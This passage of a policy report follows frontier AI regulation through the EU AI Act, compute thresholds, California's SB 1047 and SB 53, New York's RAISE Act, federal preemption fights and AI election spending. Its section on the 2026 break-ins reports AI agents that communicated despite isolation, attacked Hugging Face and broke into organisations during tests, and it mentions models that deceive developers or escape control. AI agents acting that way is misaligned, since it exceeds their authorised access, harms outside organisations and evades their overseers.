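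This was a binding duty, the fourth of the five levels of influence, but it was short-lived. The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun to require the reports. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule, which it never completed, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had created the duty without a vote in Congress, so Trump could end it the same way. The duty probably changed little at the companies, since the leading ones were already testing their models. It mainly gave officials information that the companies could otherwise have refused to share.

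### How general-purpose models got into the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft classified AI systems by use, with the strictest duties on high-risk uses such as hiring. General-purpose models have no single use, so the draft barely covered them. If a firm in Lyon built a tool for screening job applicants on an American company's language model, the firm would be responsible for the tool's faults, although only the American company knew how it had trained the model and could change the training.

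FLI used this kind of argument in 2021, when it began pressing for the Act to cover general-purpose systems. But in November 2021 the Council, which represents national governments, considered a text that mentioned such systems mainly to exempt them. The following May, France, which then chaired the Council, proposed duties for them, and the governments adopted a version of that proposal in December 2022.

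They did so six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, far too soon for the chatbot to have shaped a text that officials had been negotiating for months. FLI therefore has a stronger claim to influence here than in Britain, where almost everything happened after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT probably led the European Parliament to go further in June 2023, when it voted for separate duties on developers of foundation models.

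Like FLI, more than 50 researchers and institutions, including the AI Now Institute and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, argued in April 2023 against exempting general-purpose AI from the EU AI Act. Most of them were concerned about discrimination and corporate power, and several had openly criticised FLI. Because politicians could support including general-purpose AI without believing in existential risk, the demand was easier to win, but FLI's influence is harder to measure.

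OpenAI, Google and Microsoft lobbied to limit developers' duties, but the most serious resistance came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models, with no penalties at first. They wanted to protect European developers, above all Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs.

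Negotiators settled the dispute in December with two tiers of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

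The threshold probably made the compromise easier. Parliament got binding duties for the models that worried it most, and the three governments knew that Mistral's models of the time were well below it. It is less clear who first suggested 10^25. Biden's order, then six weeks old, had shown that a government could base rules on compute, but the Europeans chose a threshold one-tenth as high.

The safety field's influence is easier to see in the Act's wording. The preamble mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", as well as models that copy themselves, in language few legislators would have used in 2021.

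Safety researchers then helped turn the Act's general duties into detailed instructions. The Commission asked independent experts to draft the voluntary code of practice. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups working on risk, and Anderljung was a vice-chair of another. The code appeared on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among its signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must meet the law's requirements in some other way.

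### The Commission's powers and their first use

The European rules cover more models than Biden's order did and ask more of their developers.

| | Biden's order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^25 operations; the Commission can also designate smaller models |
| Period | Reporting from early 2024 to January 2025 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
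| Developers' duties | Report on training, security and test results | Notify the Commission, test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| Government's powers | Demand information | Demand information, test models, order changes, impose fines, restrict or recall models |

Developers must address risks including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe €600 million. Models already on sale when the duties began have extra time to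 comply.

The Commission's AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that this set went to some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

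The second set mattered to copyright holders and had little to do with catastrophic risk. Press accounts have sometimes treated the two sets as one, and Arab 48 wrote in October that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies. A request for information does not mean a company has broken the law, though a misleading answer can lead to a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model.

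The Commission made a stronger threat after the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI.

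No American official has comparable powers over frontier models, but the EU's powers may be hard to use against the danger that prompted the threat. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, whereas a recall removes a model from customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the Act has exceptions for models that companies use only internally. In October, Virkkunen responded to such doubts by saying that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Commission has not yet shown how it would apply them to a model that nobody outside the company can use.

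### Whether compute measures the right thing

Critics of compute thresholds object that a model's danger depends on what it can do, and that developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After two years, a developer could match the model in the earlier example, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, with 9 × 10^24. The new model would be as dangerous as the old one but would fall below the EU's threshold.

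Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance by the same amount as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. In the large models they knew of, the improvements usually added about 1% to total compute, and at most about 14%. After a tenfold gain, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 6 × 10^25, but even with 14% added, its recorded total would be about 6.8 × 10^24.

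The EU counts this extra compute. Heim and Koessler would leave it out because it was small and awkward to measure. They wrote in May 2024, before companies began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning after the main training run, so the argument that it is small has become weaker.

A third way to raise performance is to use more compute when the model answers a question. The model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training if the model answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can work on the answer for longer. No existing threshold counts this extra compute.

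Some specialised models may be dangerous at a much smaller scale. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold but above the one the order set for biological models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should use its power to designate the model anyway. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that compute figures are hard to check because regulators rely on what developers report.

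One of the critics, Sara Hooker, who had contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, questioned in 2024 whether compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler, who both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, answered that she had misunderstood what thresholds are for. They agreed that compute is a crude measure of ability and an even cruder measure of risk. They wanted governments to use compute only as an "initial filter" to decide which models to examine more closely, and to base most safety requirements on the results of that examination.

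Compute suits that purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts, while tests of dangerous abilities require a working model. It is also easy to calculate, and the companies that rent out computers could help verify it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests can't cover every risk, so a model that passes them may still be dangerous. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defends the method as an imperfect but easy way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

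The EU mostly uses its compute threshold as a filter. The developer of a model above the threshold has to assess that model's risks, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on other evidence, such as the size and quality of the training data. This addresses the complaint that compute is only loosely related to danger, but a filter can still fail by letting too many dangerous models through.

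The most capable models will probably stay above the compute threshold, because their developers combine better methods with more compute. The threshold is more likely to miss cheaper models that match them a year or two later. If the main worry is an ability that nobody has seen before, such as a new way of escaping human control, watching the most capable models is enough. Missing the cheaper models matters more if the worry is that a model could help someone make a pathogen, because they would be just as dangerous and more people could get hold of them.

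These arguments favour a lower threshold, but the political pressure in Europe has been to raise it. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, or tenfold about every 20 months, so a threshold that covered a handful of models in 2023 covers many more now. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Bengio also supported revising the threshold and letting companies rebut the presumption that their model is risky.

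A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer companies, but it would exempt some capable models from scrutiny. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10^25 in September.

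The US government now measures AI ability directly. Under an order that Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" by testing their hacking skills on a classified benchmark. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and the order creates no licensing requirement.

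A test of hacking skill measures danger more directly than a count of operations does. But it doesn't cover pathogens, and outsiders can't check a classified benchmark. Developers also can't tell before training whether a model will qualify, which they could under Biden's threshold. Several American states still use the 10^26 threshold in their own laws.

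## Frontier AI laws in the US states, and the federal bill

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending the only American rule that required developers to tell the government about dangerous models. State legislators were already working on their own rules. California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

### SB 1047 and the veto

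In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means that it proposes the idea, helps draft the bill and campaigns for it. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 had three sponsors in 2024. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the one-sentence statement on extinction. The others were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly on economic inequality. Because they were publicly named as sponsors, their involvement is easier to establish than that of safety organisations in most laws.

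The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that both houses passed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol setting out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it for ordinary work inside the company. An outside auditor would have checked all this every year from 2026, and the developer would have had 72 hours to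 report a safety incident to the attorney general. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

If a violation led to death, injury or damage, or threatened public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

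The coalition behind the bill went well beyond people who worry about extinction. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Their press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists as supporters Hinton and Bengio, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several large unions and about 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood. It also offers journalists interviews with Stuart Russell of CHAI and with Cullen O'Keefe, who had helped write the paper that suggested the 10^26 threshold.

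OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the Chamber of Commerce, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House. Andrew Ng, who had once compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, also opposed it. In 2024 he argued instead that safety depends on how people use a technology, since an electric motor can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The comparison fits most software, but it works less well for a model that can act by itself, or for precautions that only its developer can take, such as guarding the weights.

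Open models were a particular worry because a developer that published its weights might have been held responsible for harm done with copies that other people had modified. The duty to shut a model down, however, applied only to copies that the developer controlled.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim that the state should leave the subject to Washington.

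Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom's first objection is hard to take at face value, since a year later he signed a law that used the same compute threshold and put its main duties on even fewer companies. The strength of the opposition probably mattered more to him than he said.

Newsom's message also suggests what California would have done without the safety organisations. He said that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen AI bills on "specific, known risks", so the state was going to regulate AI anyway. The sponsors can claim credit for the attempt to regulate catastrophes that had not happened yet.

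### What survived in SB 53

Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report favoured transparency, and Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow its recommendations. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, and Anthropic supported it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

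The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. The law sets no standard for these frameworks or assessments, and it doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model or require a way to shut one down.

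The bill had been somewhat stronger earlier in the year. To satisfy its opponents, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors and kept developers' assessments of their internal models confidential. According to the analysis, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, though some groups may not have had time to respond to the last amendments.

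That analysis draws on the safety field's material throughout. Committee staff quoted the extinction statement and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and relied heavily on an international report led by Bengio. A year earlier, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) had opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of possible extinction. Open letters have seldom achieved their aims, but they did reach the legislators who were deciding how to vote.

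### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought most of it into line with California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

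The table compares the two state laws with the vetoed bill and a draft federal bill that two members of the House of Representatives published in June 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | House draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
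| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Every six months |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
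| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |
| Start | January 2025, with penalties for harm from 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Not enacted |

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which includes the audit requirement that California had dropped. Developers there will need an independent audit every year from 2028. The delay gives an auditing industry time to develop, and California's legislators had at first chosen a 2030 start date for the same reason. Without audits, a state mostly has to rely on a developer's own account of whether it followed its framework, or wait for an employee to complain.

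The idea also appealed to Republicans in Utah, but the White House opposed it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed a bill with the same 10^26 threshold, $500 million revenue figure and 15-day deadline as SB 53. A House committee passed it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and the bill did not pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter may not have been the only reason, but few Republican state senators would want to defy a Republican president over a subject that was new to them.

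### The safety framework, from promise to legal duty

The published safety framework has the best-documented history of anything in these laws. It began with a proposal from ARC Evals that Anthropic adopted in September 2023. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined ascending safety levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

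If a test showed that a new model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the policy would require Anthropic to strengthen protection for the model's weights and improve the filters on its answers before releasing it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied safeguards of this kind to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level. The policy therefore changed what at least one developer did, though that developer had written it.

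Wiener's first bill, introduced in February 2024, would have made a written protocol compulsory. Three months later, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks. By the time California passed SB 53, the practice was common enough for legislators to cite it as a reason for the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states in its findings that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

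Statutes rarely identify their source so plainly. In about two years, an idea from a small group of evaluators became a company's policy, then an international promise, and then a legal duty with a penalty. The same passage also shows that the duty was easy to win because the largest companies said they were already doing what it required, and Anthropic had reason to want its competitors held to it. The law mostly stops a developer from quietly giving up the practice.

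SB 53 leaves companies considerable room to change their safety commitments. On 24 February 2026, in the second month after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. It would now consider pausing only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the world may end up less safe. That argument is reasonable, and OpenAI had made a similar one for racing in the first place. But the original promise was valuable because it did not depend on what rivals were doing. Since rivals are rarely far behind, the new condition will rarely be met.

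SB 53 gave California no power to prevent this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. The law may not have applied anyway, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the California requirements, and had described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. So the policy's most demanding promise was probably never enforceable.

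A law that makes developers keep the promises in their own safety frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less when they revise those frameworks. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model can copy itself, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both models learn to copy themselves and both developers keep training, only the first developer has broken the law.

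Vague wording also makes enforcement harder, because a company that wrote its own rule can explain afterwards what it meant. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The penalty is also small for these companies. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer subject to the main duties, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion.

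SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, a standard they had not written themselves. It would not have fully restored Anthropic's pledge, because a developer could still have trained and tested such a model. Courts would also have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant for a technology that few judges understand. In 2025 legislators could fairly say that nobody knew enough to write detailed safety standards, and that publishing frameworks was a way to find out what worked. That argument gets weaker each year that nobody uses the information to set a standard.

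### Attempts to override the states

While the states were copying California, the technology industry and its allies in Washington were trying to stop them, mainly through preemption.

Their first attempt was the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. AI safety groups had campaigned against the moratorium, but so had many others, including state attorneys general, Republican governors and organisations that protect children online. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the final push to remove it, was concerned about children and musicians. She had negotiated a shorter version with its main supporter, Ted Cruz, before turning against it. The moratorium might well have failed without the safety groups' opposition. A second attempt, in that year's defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill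 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws he considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. By June 2026 the campaign had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The administration's letter to Utah was more successful.

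The next proposal offered safety rules in exchange for preemption. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo an audit every six months. The draft would have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law, with $300 million over three years.

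Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites lawyers at DLA Piper who thought these rules drew on the California, New York and Illinois laws. The draft's figures support this view. Like SB 53, it defined a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage. It also used California's revenue threshold and both of its reporting deadlines. So many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, though the round $1 billion figure alone could be. The safety organisations that sponsored SB 53 therefore influenced a federal bill, although they probably did not write any of it.

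Several of their allies still opposed it. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the "current floor" of state law into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group bought advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think it justified preempting state laws. Unions and consumer groups also objected, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year preemption.

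Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into smaller bills. On 23 July they introduced the one containing the safety rules, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations. It would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No existing state law contains such a power. Among proposals with bipartisan backing, this power is the closest to the "off switch" that MIRI has asked for, although it would apply to one model at a time and only in an emergency.

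Section 9(b) of the bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version in which state laws that protect people better than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast calls this "floor preemption". Suppose the final act gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. New York's deadline would lapse if the federal rule were a ceiling, but if it were a floor, a developer with customers in New York would still have to report within 72 hours. Under a floor, Illinois could also keep its audits even if Congress dropped them from the federal bill.

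The safety groups had asked for exactly this change before Trahan made it, and the campaign against preemption gave her a reason to change the bill. She had the chance to do so because Democrats had won both houses of Congress on 3 November, so from January she would depend much less on Republicans, who wanted a ceiling.

### The break-ins of 2026 as a rival cause

In the summer of 2026, incidents involving the laboratories' own systems strengthened the case for regulation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. METR, the evaluation group that grew out of ARC Evals, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the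 earliest in April. It reported a fourth case in September, and OpenAI admitted that its agents had probed US government websites.

These incidents can't explain the state laws, because California, New York and Illinois had all acted before the incidents became public. They can't explain the main duties in the FRONTIER Act either. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but they had already published most of its contents in June.

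In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed making the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, according to Politico's account in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Without safety organisations, members of Congress would probably still have responded to the break-ins, but they would more likely have treated them as ordinary computer crime, as Hawley and Murphy partly do. The earlier work in the states also gave them a set of duties to strengthen.

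In response, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised to strengthen their internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. It is still a change for the administration, which seven months earlier had told Utah that a bill on safety plans and incident reports was unfixable. The timing suggests that the break-ins were the main cause, along with the companies' own calls that month for a slower pace.

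California's SB 53 may unintentionally give the accord some legal force. The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company falsely announced that it had appointed an auditor under the accord, the state's attorney general could arguably sue it.

On a plain reading, though, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. A reportable incident must involve death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause might apply if the agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, so whether it applies is open to dispute.

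SB 1047, the vetoed bill, would have covered the attack more clearly. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 also started with a broader definition, but to reduce opposition, legislators narrowed some categories to events that cause actual harm. That concession looked minor in 2025, but it may have excluded the 2026 attack from the law.

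SB 53 does address internal use in other ways. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used only internally gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of such risks, normally every three months. The office may therefore have received some warning of this kind of danger, but outsiders can't tell because the summaries are confidential.

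### The position in December 2026

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Trahan has not released the full text of her new version, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. She may go ahead without him, according to Politico. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills and look into incidents as they happen.

The new Democratic majorities make a hearing and a vote more likely, but Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill that the president dislikes therefore has little chance of becoming law, and he has shown no sign of wanting one that leaves stricter state laws in place.

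People close to the negotiations doubt that Congress will pass a comprehensive law soon. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia and Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said they did not expect one within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who represents large technology companies, expected Congress to do something but questioned how much it would cover. He also said audits face a practical problem because nobody has yet agreed what an auditor should measure.

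For now the state laws are the only binding American rules written for catastrophic risk from frontier models. In practice their effect extends well beyond those states, because anyone can read the framework a developer publishes to comply with California's law. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From the same date, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents developers have reported, and the first summary will give outsiders some idea of whether any incidents meet the narrow definition. In Utah, Fiefia, newly elected to the state Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill.

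## Safety money and industry money in the 2026 US elections

Three state legislators who had written AI laws ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026: Alex Bores of New York, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Donors worried about AI had previously paid mostly for research and for fellows in congressional offices, but some now also paid for advertisements to influence congressional elections. Technology industry donors who wanted lighter rules spent a similar amount. Bores lost, Wiener and Rutinel won, and both sides claimed success.

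### What a super PAC may do

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) traces this freedom to the Supreme Court's 2010 Citizens United decision. A super PAC can't give the money to a candidate, so it mostly buys advertisements. It has to name its donors, but a type of nonprofit called a 501(c)(4) does not, and it can pass money to a super PAC. Voters then see only the nonprofit's name. Election work can't be the nonprofit's main activity, which usually means that less than half of the nonprofit's spending can go to it.

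AI groups' advertisements often don't mention AI. One for Val Hoyle, a Democrat from Oregon, praised her for standing up to drug companies. The donors want a friendly legislator in office, and advertisements about drug prices may win her more votes than advertisements about rules for frontier models.

The cryptocurrency industry had used this approach successfully in 2024. Its super PAC, Fairshake, helped candidates who favoured crypto and attacked those who didn't, often without mentioning crypto. According to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* (2025), Fairshake's side won almost all the races it spent on, and its spending probably persuaded other politicians to go easy on crypto.

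### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future copied that model, and Fairshake's former spokesman, Josh Vlasto, helps run it. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants light federal rules that would override state laws. It has one super PAC for each party and a nonprofit called Build American AI. Reuters found in federal records that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given a combined $50 million.

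Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future. They gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. OpenAI says both gifts were personal, and Leading the Future says it has never received money from OpenAI.

Other evidence makes the separation less clear. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, advised on setting up the network, though he says he is no longer involved. In May 2026 Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, wrote in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI denied it. Leamer may have meant Brockman when he wrote "OpenAI", but outsiders can't check because Build American AI doesn't publish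 its donors.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). He and five other Anthropic employees together gave over $2.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026).

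### An AI company on the safety side

Critics could fairly ask why Anthropic, an AI company, was paying for the campaign to regulate AI. David Sacks had already accused the company of seeking rules that would favour it over competitors.

Anthropic (2026) replied in February that good rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that they should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. In July it said that governments should be able to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. That would go well beyond Anthropic's current legal duties and could block its own releases, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the request very well.

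Anthropic says it also barred Public First Action from using either gift to influence a candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026). The company had not mentioned this restriction when it announced the first gift, and many news outlets assumed the money would pay for election advertisements. It disclosed the restriction only when a reporter asked whether the gift broke the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

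The restriction also achieves less than it seems to. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey needs leaders like Josh Gottheimer and asking people to phone him in support of AI safeguards. Because it didn't tell anyone how to vote, it may not legally count as election work. Anthropic's money also allows more of other donors' money to go to elections. If a nonprofit must spend less than half of its money on elections, every $40 million it spends on public education lets it spend almost $40 million on elections.

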